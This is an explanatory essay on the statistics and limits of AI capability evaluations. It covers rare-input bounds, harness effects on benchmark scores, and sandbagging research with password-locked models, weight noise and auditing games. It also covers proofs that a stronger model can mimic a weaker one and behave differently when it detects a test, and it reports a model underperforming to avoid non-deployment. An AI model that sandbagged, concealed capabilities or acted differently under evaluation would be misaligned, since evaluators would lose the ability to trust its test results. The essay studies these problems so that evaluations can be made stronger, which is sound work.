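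Their abstract does not name the evaluations, so readers cannot use it to check the finding. The website of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists the abstract without a track or review status, whereas the paper by Wu and colleagues on finite tests is in the conference's proceedings. The calculations above follow from standard probability regardless of the abstract's status, but the claim about published evaluations needs independent confirmation.

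### "No significant difference" in a biology laboratory

A randomised trial shows how easily people can mistake weak evidence of a difference for evidence of no difference. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models, and 77 to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

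The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The four successes disprove the claim that a novice with these models cannot do the work. Since novices without them succeeded about as often, the safety question is whether the models increase the success rate.

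The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, meaning the completion rate was slightly lower with the models. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models that cut the completion rate by three quarters and with models that more than double it. "No significant difference" means only that the interval includes 1. To claim that there is no important effect, the researchers would have needed an interval entirely below a ratio chosen in advance as the smallest that matters.

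Hong and colleagues state that their trial was too small. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people finished than they expected. At the completion rate they observed in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Suppose the true completion rate is 6% in both groups. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.5 or more between the groups' rates with 95% confidence, researchers would need nearly 1,200 people in each group, by the usual approximation. Trials like this one take eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, so few evaluators could run one that large.

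Other results from the trial point towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without them. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they registered in advance, but it still makes "no effect" a poor summary of the trial.

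The difference was much clearer on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Answering questions and handling cells are different tasks, so the two studies don't conflict. The laboratory trial also used models that are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using its result to estimate the worst-case risk.

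### Several groups of users

A bound on the success rate holds for the distribution from which the evaluator drew the trials. A released system has many kinds of users, who send different inputs and may have different success rates. Wu and colleagues, whose theorem about circuits concerned the worst case, also studied how many tests it takes to estimate an average rate for each of m such groups. They call each group's distribution of inputs an environment.

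If the environments are unrelated, testing one gives no information about the others. In the proof, each environment contains a single input, and the system's rate on it is either slightly above or slightly below one half, independently of the rest. An evaluator with n tests and m environments can run only n/m tests per environment on average. Telling the two possible rates apart in one environment requires a number of tests proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so the total is proportional to m/ε². Looking only for the environment with the highest rate takes no fewer tests, because any environment might have it.

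Bounding the success rate with a run of failures takes fewer than 1/ε² trials per group, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of groups, m. Showing that the rate is below 1% in each of 100 unrelated groups takes 299 failures per group, or 29,900 in total, before any correction for multiple testing.

When groups send some of the same inputs, an evaluator can draw every test input from one distribution, q, and reuse the results for each group. If group i sends input z with probability pᵢ(z), the evaluator multiplies the result on z by pᵢ(z)/q(z). Inputs that are more common in the group than in the tests then count for more, and the expected value of the weighted result equals the group's success rate. However, a few results with very large weights may dominate the estimate and make it erratic.

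The chi-squared divergence measures this danger. It is the average of (pᵢ(z)/q(z) − 1)² over inputs drawn from q, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical. The chi-squared radius, V, is the smallest value the evaluator can achieve for the largest divergence of any group by choosing q. Wu and colleagues prove that a number of tests proportional to (1 + V) log(m/δ)/ε² is enough to estimate all m rates, where δ is the permitted chance of error. This number depends on the number of groups mainly through its logarithm, which they show is unavoidable in general, even if V is at most 1.

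Suppose there are 100 groups, and each group draws 90% of its requests from a pool that all the groups share and 10% from a specialised pool of its own. Under the best q, about 47% of the tests come from the shared pool, and the rest are divided equally among the 100 specialised pools. The specialised pools get over half the tests, although they supply only a tenth of each group's requests, because each one would otherwise get very few. The factor 1 + V is then 3.61, compared with 100 if the groups had nothing in common.

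### Inputs that the tests almost never include

This method fails when a user chooses inputs that q almost never produces. Suppose a system succeeds only when a prompt contains a phrasing that occurs once in a million draws from q. An evaluator who draws 300 prompts will almost certainly miss it and correctly report a success rate below 1%, but a user who knows the phrasing can get the system to succeed every time.

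Reweighting the results gives an estimate that is correct on average over many evaluations but unreliable in any single one. For that user, the weight on the phrasing is a million. Nearly every evaluation gives an estimate of zero, and about one in 3,300 gives 3,333, even though a success rate can't exceed 1. If q never produces the phrasing, the weight is undefined and the tests place no limit on the user's success rate.

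A mismatch on rare inputs is harmless only if the user also seldom sends them. Wu and colleagues describe an environment that differs from q only in how often it produces a small set of inputs. If it produces them 0.1% of the time and q produces them once in a billion draws, those inputs can contribute at most 0.1 percentage points to the success rate, even though the divergence is about 1,000, which suggests that the evaluator needs an enormous number of tests. More generally, if two distributions never differ by more than d in the probability they give to any set of inputs, the success rates differ by at most d. An evaluator could therefore add d to the 3/n bound if they can justify a value for d. For an attacker who can write any prompt, d may be close to 1.

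Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers unsafe behaviour that depends on a trigger that is rare in testing but common in use. An evaluator limited to inputs and outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk while the expected number of tests containing the trigger is small. If that number is 1 and inputs are drawn independently, about 37% of evaluations contain no trigger. Running more tests helps little unless it raises the expected number substantially, so for a trigger that occurs once in a billion test inputs, a million tests are hardly better than a thousand.

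### Rates too low to test directly

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft software long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered software that had to fail extremely rarely because a failure could kill people. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the 3/n rule requires three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would reduce this to 34 years, which is still too long for most projects.

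Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid so much testing. One is to write several versions of a program separately and let them vote. If two versions each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were independent, they would rarely fail together. But the engineer has to know that the failures are independent, and testing that assumption at the required level means looking for joint failures that are extremely rare. The same objection applies to a developer who multiplies a low chance that a model writes an exploit by a low chance that a filter lets it through, because an unusual wording might cause both.

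Researchers have since tried to estimate very small probabilities in language models with far fewer trials. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that ordinary sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero for such outputs, so it can't distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. They tried to estimate how often a particular token would be the top choice of small models with one, two or four layers. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Each estimation method could then use only about 65,000 runs.

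One type of method, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely and reweights the results, as in the calculation for groups of users. The other type extrapolates from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. The best method of this type splits each recorded activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. If the parts are independent, 65,000 runs provide over four billion artificial cases. Both types were more accurate than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best overall. But importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the output in question. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. A search would find no such input, although the probability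 of that output is easy to calculate by treating the code as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested these methods on the same small models. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero, which an evaluator could mistake for evidence of absence. The method that recombines activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, because the two parts it combines aren't fully independent. Parulekar and Liu also object that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which an evaluator of a real system wouldn't have.

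Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for instance, could be nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance given the previous step. The method measures how close each activation is to producing the token, keeps the closest, varies them and repeats. It was usually less biased than the alternatives, but its accuracy depends on a fitted description of which activations are typical, and some of its estimates were much too low where that description was poor. Underestimates are the dangerous error when claiming that a capability is absent. When Parulekar and Liu penalised them heavily, the older method that overestimates performed better.

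These experiments concern single tokens in tiny models, whereas an exploit is a long output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies larger commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its method uses more information than a record of failures provides. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour. Two queries that both failed may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a trillion. When the behaviour is a specified answer, the evaluator can calculate its elicitation probability directly from the model's token probabilities.

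"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" uses the most dangerous queries in a small set to forecast how likely the most dangerous query in a larger set is to succeed. Let p be the success probability of a query at the threshold of the top 1/n. The paper assumes that −log(−log p) rises linearly with log n, as one form of extreme value theory predicts. Suppose p is 10^-6 at the top 1% and 10^-4 at the top 0.1%. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies the exponent by two thirds, taking it from −6 to −4, then to about −2.7 and −1.8. The forecast for the top query in 100,000 is therefore about 1.7%, although a test of 1,000 queries might well have produced no success.

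Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among up to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time. A developer can use such a forecast as a warning that a run of failures is about to end, but a tenfold margin of error in either direction is too wide to certify that a rate is below a threshold.

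The forecast also assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. Their experiments extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond the test set. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion requires extending a line by six orders of magnitude, and the method fits that line to only the ten highest results in the test. If one query in ten million contains a phrasing that always works, those ten results would probably not reveal it.

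## Systems that do less than they can

A run of failures in testing puts an upper bound on a system's success rate in use only if the system does as well in the test as it would in use. It may do worse for two reasons. The evaluator may choose a setting that doesn't bring out the system's best performance, such as a confusing prompt or a scaffold that discards useful information, which is called under-elicitation. Or the system may be sandbagging, meaning deliberately underperforming. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, use "sandbagging" whether the underperformance originates with the developer or the system itself.

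The two problems need different remedies. If a bad prompt caused the failures, an evaluator who tries a wide variety of prompts will often find a better one. If a system underperforms whenever it recognises a dangerous task, all the prompts may fail for the same reason, and trying more adds almost no evidence.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had two scores on it, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the two scores to different harnesses, the software that connects the model to the games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses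 long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores used different levels of reasoning effort, but this explains very little of the gap, since at maximum effort the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. More effort didn't always help within the Standard harness, where "none" beat "low" by almost 18 points. An evaluator who tested only the low setting in that harness would have reported 17.5% for a model that could reach 99.9%.

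The run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000 and the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, so a smaller budget does not explain the lower score either. An evaluator can therefore spend more on a test and still get a much worse estimate of what the system can do.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its provider designed for it. Both measurements are reasonable, but they answer different questions. TNW warns that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. A claim that a model lacks a capability should be judged against the model's highest score from any setting in the stated range.

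OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. After OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and the condensing of long conversations, Sol completed all six levels. Anyone relying on the leaderboard could easily have concluded that current models could not play the game.

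Tools and repeated attempts can have effects just as large, as Project Naptime showed with GPT-4 Turbo. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, where it could write and run its own code. For one maze game, it wrote a route finder, then separate programs for the combat rules and the moving guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

Fine-tuning can also raise the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained several models on a single worked solution to one task. Two models that weren't sandbagging each gained about 10 percentage points, one on difficult science questions and the other on a set of reasoning problems. Most of the models also rose to nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe. Their opponent always played the same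 way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the worked solution. The tic-tac-toe training therefore probably taught the models an answer instead of bringing out a skill they already had.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, the prompt can ask the model to act as a professional translator, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. This definition suits a study of what the model knows, but it is too narrow for a safety decision if users can attach the dictionary themselves.

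### Models with a known hidden capability

Evaluators who find no dangerous capability normally have no way to check whether they missed one. Researchers work around this by building models with a known capability that is hidden by default. A password-locked model does a task well if the prompt contains a specific password, and otherwise performs like a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to measure the model's full ability, then see how much of it they can recover without the password.

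Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models on coding problems, competition mathematics, explaining errors in code, and multiple-choice questions, then tried to recover the hidden ability by fine-tuning. On tasks that call for long answers, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Explaining code errors also calls for long answers, but training on reference answers left the model well below the level it reached with the password.

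The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When a weaker model supplied them, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own true ability, however many examples it was trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which was fine-tuned on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude and then tested for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities. If the earlier model was much weaker at those tasks, the training may not have brought out everything Claude 3 could do.

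Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The evaluator lets the model produce many answers, marks them, and trains it to give more answers like the correct ones. This recovered most of the ability on coding and on explaining errors, provided that the locked model's initial answers were good enough. It worked less well on mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

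Other researchers have studied models that underperform only on selected subjects. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes the test by van der Weij and colleagues that gave sandbagging its name. In that test, a model instructed to withhold dangerous knowledge gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under control instructions. Changing the instructions was enough to restore its performance. The test shows that a model can underperform on one subject when told to, but not that any model would do so on its own.

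*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of recovering hidden capabilities, including from models locked by a different method, circuit-breaking. According to the summary in Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), prompting alone revealed the true ability of both kinds of locked model on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning revealed the circuit-broken model's ability on a coding task. An evaluator who had developed a method on multiple-choice questions could therefore have trusted prompting on the coding task, where it did not work on the circuit-broken model.

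In all these experiments, someone had instructed or trained the model to underperform. There is also some evidence that models underperform without being instructed to. *Lessons from a Chimp* recounts a study in which a model learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. It then did worse, and cited the deployment rule in its written reasoning. Evaluators can easily catch a model that explains its underperformance, but only if the explanation appears in text they can read.

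### Adding noise to the weights

Tice and colleagues developed a test that needs no demonstrations. They add small random numbers to a model's weights, retest it on the same questions, and repeat this with larger numbers. This noise normally damages a model, so one performing at full ability should score lower. If a model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt whatever is suppressing its performance before it destroys the skill itself, in which case the score rises for a while. Their improvement ratio is the best score at any noise level divided by the score without noise.

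The ratio ranged from 1.18 to 10.3 for models instructed to underperform, depending on the model and the questions, and from 1.00 to 1.14 for the same models under normal instructions. Two password-locked models had ratios of 5.0 and 3.1 without the password. Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best, but it then came across a note with an incentive to score badly. It got 66.6% on a set of 30 arithmetic problems, and two noisy versions of it got 100%.

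These ratios make the test look more decisive than it is. A model that starts at 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, because it can't score more than 100%, whereas a model that starts at 10% could have a ratio as high as 10. The sandbagging models started low and the comparison models started high, so part of the difference in their ratios came from their starting scores. A fairer comparison would be with a model that scores as badly as the sandbagging one without sandbagging.

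Taylor and colleagues later tried weight noise on two models that another team had trained to underperform and avoid detection. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.04 on tasks where they weren't. The difference was statistically significant, but individual results overlapped too much to be useful. A score that doesn't rise under noise is therefore weak evidence that nothing is hidden. Many dangerous capabilities involve harder tasks, where Tice and colleagues themselves expect the effect to shrink because the skills required may be as fragile as the mechanism that hides them.

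### The auditing games

The two models came from an auditing game, in which a red team builds models and a blue team has to find out which of them are sandbagging. The red team produced five models and chose the tasks. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on at least one task unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were benign, though the red team could give them odd habits to mislead the blue team.

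In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and inspect their internal activity, but it couldn't train them. It classified one of the five models correctly, detecting Oak but missing Cedar and wrongly flagging all three benign models. One of those three was a copy of the model the team had received as a trustworthy example, with some extra layers that did nothing. The team expected it to be more capable than the example, so they found its ordinary mistakes suspicious.

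Much of the blue team's error came from prompting. The team looked for prompts that raised a model's score by a surprising amount, expecting a sandbagging model to have more hidden capability. But benign models also improved, sometimes under prompts unrelated to the task, and some improved more than Cedar did. Large improvements from prompting therefore indicated poor elicitation as often as sandbagging.

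In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. One correct demonstration per task brought out Cedar's full ability, and the team identified it with confidence. But it reclassified Oak as benign. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises, and the team ran out of time before it could train models on tasks that require tools. It trained Oak on other tasks, which did not improve its hacking score. In the end, two of the team's five classifications were correct.

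After the game, Taylor and colleagues trained Oak on one hacking demonstration, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. That rise would probably have revealed that Oak had been underperforming. But the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so the demonstration must have done more than remove the underperformance. An evaluator without the password would have overestimated how far below its ability Oak had been scoring.

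Oak's case differs from an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who could often unlock one subject by training on another. Their model was underperforming on both subjects, so training on either could undo the behaviour in general. Training on subjects outside the lock wasn't very effective. Oak had nothing to unlock on the tasks the blue team used. An evaluator who can't demonstrate the dangerous task and trains on a harmless substitute is in the same position as the blue team.

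Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, because detection requires an evaluator to explain why a score rose, while removal only requires making sure that no model ends up below its true ability. An unexpected improvement in a benign model does no harm in that case. Removal is also what an absence claim requires. The evidence is thin, because it comes from one blue team and two sandbagging models built on the same base model, and the tasks had clear right answers.

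### Mahran's partition theory

In these experiments, some investigators missed some hidden capabilities. Mahran asks whether better investigators could always find them using only inputs and outputs. His answer comes from a theory of which inputs a system can tell apart. The paper is a single-author preprint from October 2026, although its central proofs are short enough to check by hand.

Let P(s) be how an input s appears to an agent, which may be an AI system or an evaluator. The agent can't tell two inputs apart if P(s) = P(s′), and such inputs belong to the same group. These groups form the agent's partition of the inputs. The theory's only axiom is that an agent's output depends only on how the input appears to it, so the output is E(P(s)) for some rule E. An agent is at least as discriminating as another if each of its groups lies entirely within one of the other's groups. The less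 discriminating agent merges inputs much as Ashby's less discriminating observer merges states.

Four short programs are enough to show what follows. Programs w and x have no flaw, y has a flaw on line 3, and z has a flaw on line 8. The task is to name the faulty line or answer "none". The agents have the following partitions:

- The evaluator can't tell w from x, but recognises y and z, so its groups are {w, x}, {y} and {z}.
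- The weak system notices that a program has a flaw but not where it is, so its groups are {w, x} and {y, z}.
- The strong system tells all four programs apart.

| Program | Correct answer | Weak system | Strong system doing its best | Strong system imitating the weak one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | none | none | none | none |
| x | none | none | none | none |
| y | line 3 | line 3 | line 3 | line 3 |
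| z | line 8 | line 3 | line 8 | line 3 |

The weak system has to give y and z the same answer because it cannot distinguish them. No answer is correct for both, so it must get at least one wrong. Merging w and x causes no error, since "none" is correct for both. Mahran's general result is that a system fails at least one of two inputs if it merges them and they have no correct answer in common. However, the evaluator has to test both inputs to detect the failure, since the weak system would get full marks on a test with only w, x and y.

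The strong system can avoid every mistake, but it can also reproduce the weak system's mistakes. Each of its groups lies within one of the weak system's groups, so it can always determine which group the weak system would put a program in. For example, it can recognise z, determine that the weak system would confuse z with y, and answer "line 3". Formally, a function h maps the strong system's view of any input to the weak system's view. If the strong system applies h and then the weak system's rule, the two systems give the same output for every input, so no series of tests can distinguish them.

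Mahran proves that if an examinee can draw every distinction its evaluator can, it can match any agent whose answers depend only on those distinctions. The weak system is such an agent because the evaluator can draw every distinction that the weak system can. A system can ignore a distinction it draws, but it can't use one it doesn't draw. Correct answers therefore establish a minimum for what a system can distinguish, while wrong answers establish a maximum only if the system is cooperating. Barnett and Thiergart also argue that evaluations give only lower bounds, but their reason is that capabilities are hard to elicit.

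Mahran warns that evaluators can falsely accuse honest systems of concealment. Suppose a strong system hides only distinctions that the evaluator can't draw, such as the one between w and x, and so answers all four questions correctly. An evaluator who treats wrong answers as a sign of concealment will accuse the honest weak system and clear the strong one. Mahran therefore recommends testing any detection method on honestly weak models that appear to be at the same level as the concealing ones. This comparison would also answer the objection to the improvement ratio.

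The theory idealises the agent by assuming that it has no memory of earlier tests and that it either can or can't tell two inputs apart. A language model may tell them apart only most of the time. The theory also treats any random numbers as part of the input. If the evaluator can't control them, the weak system can guess. Suppose it answers "line 3" with probability a and "line 8" otherwise, independently each time. The chance that it gets both y and z right is a(1 − a), which is at most 1/4. If the evaluator tests each program five times, the chance that all ten answers are correct is below one in a thousand.

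Another idealisation is that the strong system can work out the rule it needs. The theorem shows that a suitable rule exists, but following it requires information about how the weak system would answer and the ability to compute those answers. If the strong system gets them wrong, a careful evaluator may notice that its mistakes differ from the weaker model's. This wouldn't prove concealment, since an honest system could also make unusual mistakes.

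The theory can hardly ever establish an inability in a language model that can repeat any prompt word for word, although this is where an evaluator would most like to use it. The proof that a system must fail applies only if the system merges two inputs. Mahran counts copying as a form of discrimination, so such a model tells every prompt apart from every other, even if it understands none of them. When it fails to write an exploit, it either can't work out the answer or doesn't give it, and the theory doesn't distinguish between these.

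The other half applies more easily, but part of it is close to a truism. If two systems give the same output for every input, nobody can tell them apart by their outputs. Mahran adds the conditions under which a more capable system can match a less capable one in this way. He concludes that anyone who argues from behaviour alone that a system lacks an ability must assume that the system is cooperating. This follows for systems that meet his conditions.

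### Systems that can recognise a test

A system can mislead an evaluator by behaving differently in tests, without imitating a weaker system everywhere. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) works out what this means for alignment, which is whether a system follows the goals its developers intended. The result isn't about capability, but the argument has a similar structure.

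Let θ be a hypothesis about the system's alignment that specifies how it would behave in every situation. Let Z be a signal the system can observe that is correlated with being tested, such as a style of formatting common in benchmarks. Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on Z. This definition requires neither intention nor a reliable signal. A hypothesis is verifiable under a given test if every other hypothesis gives a different probability to at least one possible result.

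A system that always follows its intended goals and one that follows them only when Z suggests a test will give the same results with the same probabilities if the signal is present throughout the test. A good result therefore only narrows the possibilities to the hypotheses that would produce it, which include both of these. Santos-Grueiro proves this under stated assumptions about how flexibly systems can respond to signals and what evaluators can observe. He also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, that complied perfectly when there were explicit signs of an evaluation but whose behaviour diverged when the same purpose was only implied. This shows that such systems are possible, but doesn't show that they are common.

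The argument also applies to capability if we replace the two hypotheses with "cannot write exploits" and "writes exploits only when nothing suggests a test". If every test prompt contains some sign that it is a test, repeated failures put no limit on the success rate for prompts without one. Evaluators can reduce this problem by making tests resemble ordinary use. They can't rule it out by inspecting their prompts, because the system may respond to a pattern nobody has noticed.

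### Why training is harder to withstand

Both theoretical results apply to a system whose weights stay fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a proof that no test can expose a system's hidden capability doesn't show that the capability would stay hidden after training. Mahran notes this exception and another for weight noise, which also changes the weights.

There is also an argument that training makes a hidden capability hard to withhold. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated answers more likely. A system that already has the skill needs only a small adjustment, while one that lacks it has to learn it from scratch. A few demonstrations should therefore help the first system much more than the second. The experiments with locked models mostly support this. In one study, a single demonstration recovered most of the hidden ability on several tasks, and in the other it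 recovered all of it for both sandbagging models.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether their result depended on the lock being only a thin layer of training over an intact skill. They trained small models on a toy task, giving some the lock from the start of training and others only at the end. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, which was still a small number.

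The argument depends on conditions that evaluators of dangerous capabilities may not be able to meet. They need good demonstrations, but these don't exist if the system's hidden ability exceeds that of any human expert, and they may be dangerous to write even if experts can produce them. The demonstrations also have to cover the task being tested, as Oak showed. Evaluators also need permission to train the model, which outsiders who use it over the internet usually don't have. Reinforcement learning reduces the need for good demonstrations, but only if the system sometimes produces a good answer and the evaluators can recognise it.

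The training also works only if the system doesn't resist it. Password-locked models follow a fixed pattern and have no evident reason to preserve it. Taylor and colleagues warn that a system which underperforms because of its own goals could be harder to unlock. It might, for example, do well on the tasks it is trained on but still underperform on others. Nobody has yet shown how far a capable system could do this, so the results on locked models may be too optimistic.

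### When fine-tuning fails too

If a system still can't exploit any of the test programs after evaluators fine-tune it on good examples of exploits, that is stronger evidence that it lacks the capability than a failure under prompting. Training can reveal a hidden skill or teach a new one, so the failure is evidence that the system wasn't hiding the skill and couldn't learn it from those examples. Training can also make a system seem to have been hiding more than it was, as it did for Oak, but this error leads to false alarms rather than to clearing a dangerous system.

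How much stronger the evidence is again depends on m, the chance that a capable system would have failed anyway. For a password-locked model and a task with good demonstrations, m is probably small, but a definite upper limit on m is much harder to justify. Taylor and colleagues' method worked on two sandbagging models out of two. Even if those two were a random sample of all sandbagging systems, the method could still fail on up to 78% of them, at 95% confidence. A failure after fine-tuning lowers the probability that the system has the capability from 50% to only 44% if m is 78%, but to just under 5% if m is 5%.

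To show with the same confidence that m is at most 5%, researchers would have to recover the hidden capability of 59 sandbagging systems in a row, drawn at random from the relevant kind. They could build 59 locked models, but they can't sample from systems that underperform for reasons nobody has observed yet. The choice between 5% and 78% therefore depends largely on judging how closely the system resembles the models in the experiments.

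Evaluators can at least check that their training works, since some training lowers performance. When the blue team trained its models to stop refusing harmful requests, no model improved and scores on most tasks fell. A failure after training like that would be weak evidence about the original system. To test a training procedure, evaluators can lock a copy of the system on a skill the system is known to have, such as ordinary debugging, and see whether the procedure recovers that skill. They have no reason to trust the procedure on exploits if it fails this test. Success rules out a badly chosen procedure, but exploits could still be hidden in some other way.

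Even then, the failure covers only the demonstrations and amount of training used. An attacker with stolen weights may have better demonstrations or far more computing time. Greenblatt and colleagues add that fine-tuning doesn't show how much a system would gain from tools or a different scaffold. A fine-tuned model in an unsuitable scaffold could still fail at tasks that the original model would complete in a better one.

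## Whether inspecting the internals supplies what behaviour cannot

In principle, an evaluator who has a language model's weights could check a simplified behavioural model against the system's internals. But the weights are billions of unlabelled numbers, and the evaluator does not know how to use them for this.

### Hubinger's case for testing understanding

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger (2023) proposes that evaluators test models' behaviour and also assess how well developers understand their models. A developer would have to show that it knows what sort of model its training produced and why. The standard would become stricter as the model's measured capabilities increased.

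Hubinger's main concern is alignment. A deceptive model has a reason to behave well in tests, so an evaluator who relies on behaviour has to outwit a capable model. He is less worried about capability tests, because he expects a model to struggle to keep underperforming while evaluators fine-tune it on the task. That is plausible when evaluators have good demonstrations and can recognise good answers. If either condition fails, they need other evidence that the capability is absent, and understanding the model might provide it.

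He wants a standard that requires enough understanding to catch dangerous failures without prescribing a particular method. He admits it's unclear how anyone could prove they understand a model, and he finds fault with three existing techniques. Causal scrubbing replaces the internal activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant, then checks whether the model still behaves the same way. A developer could pass by claiming that the whole model is relevant, which leaves nothing to replace. Auditing games measure how well investigators' tools distinguish between models, which is different from understanding a particular model. Predicting behaviour on new tasks may not require understanding either, since a developer could train a similar model and watch what it does.

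One reader of the post argued that science can refute theories but never prove them, so nobody could prove that they understand a model. Another warned that theoretical models of complex systems can always fail outside the data that supported them. Both objections apply to explanations that researchers infer from samples. They are weaker against a claim derived from the weights, because the weights are the rule the model actually follows, and a rule can have provable consequences. For example, we can prove from the rules of multiplication that the product of two odd numbers is always odd.

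A commenter also reported that the research group Redwood was trying to close the loophole in causal scrubbing by penalising larger explanations and letting an adversary search for important parts that an explanation had left out. Hubinger added in a comment that the standard should give worst-case guarantees. An explanation that is right only on average over a narrow set of inputs would give evaluators roughly the same assurance as behavioural tests.

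### Matching a network to an algorithm

The theory of causal abstraction defines when an algorithm faithfully simplifies a complicated mechanism. Researchers match groups of a network's internal numbers to the variables of the algorithm. They then check whether changing a group in the network has the same effect as changing the corresponding variable in the algorithm. This resembles Ashby's homomorphism, but the network and the algorithm must also agree when someone changes their internal states.

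Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue, for example, that a model should not replace three variables with their sum if two settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. They also criticise an earlier definition of abstraction for counting significantly different models as equivalent. That definition allows a convenient choice of probabilities to hide differences between models, and it lets researchers match interventions separately from states. In Beckers and Halpern's stricter definitions, how states correspond determines how interventions correspond.

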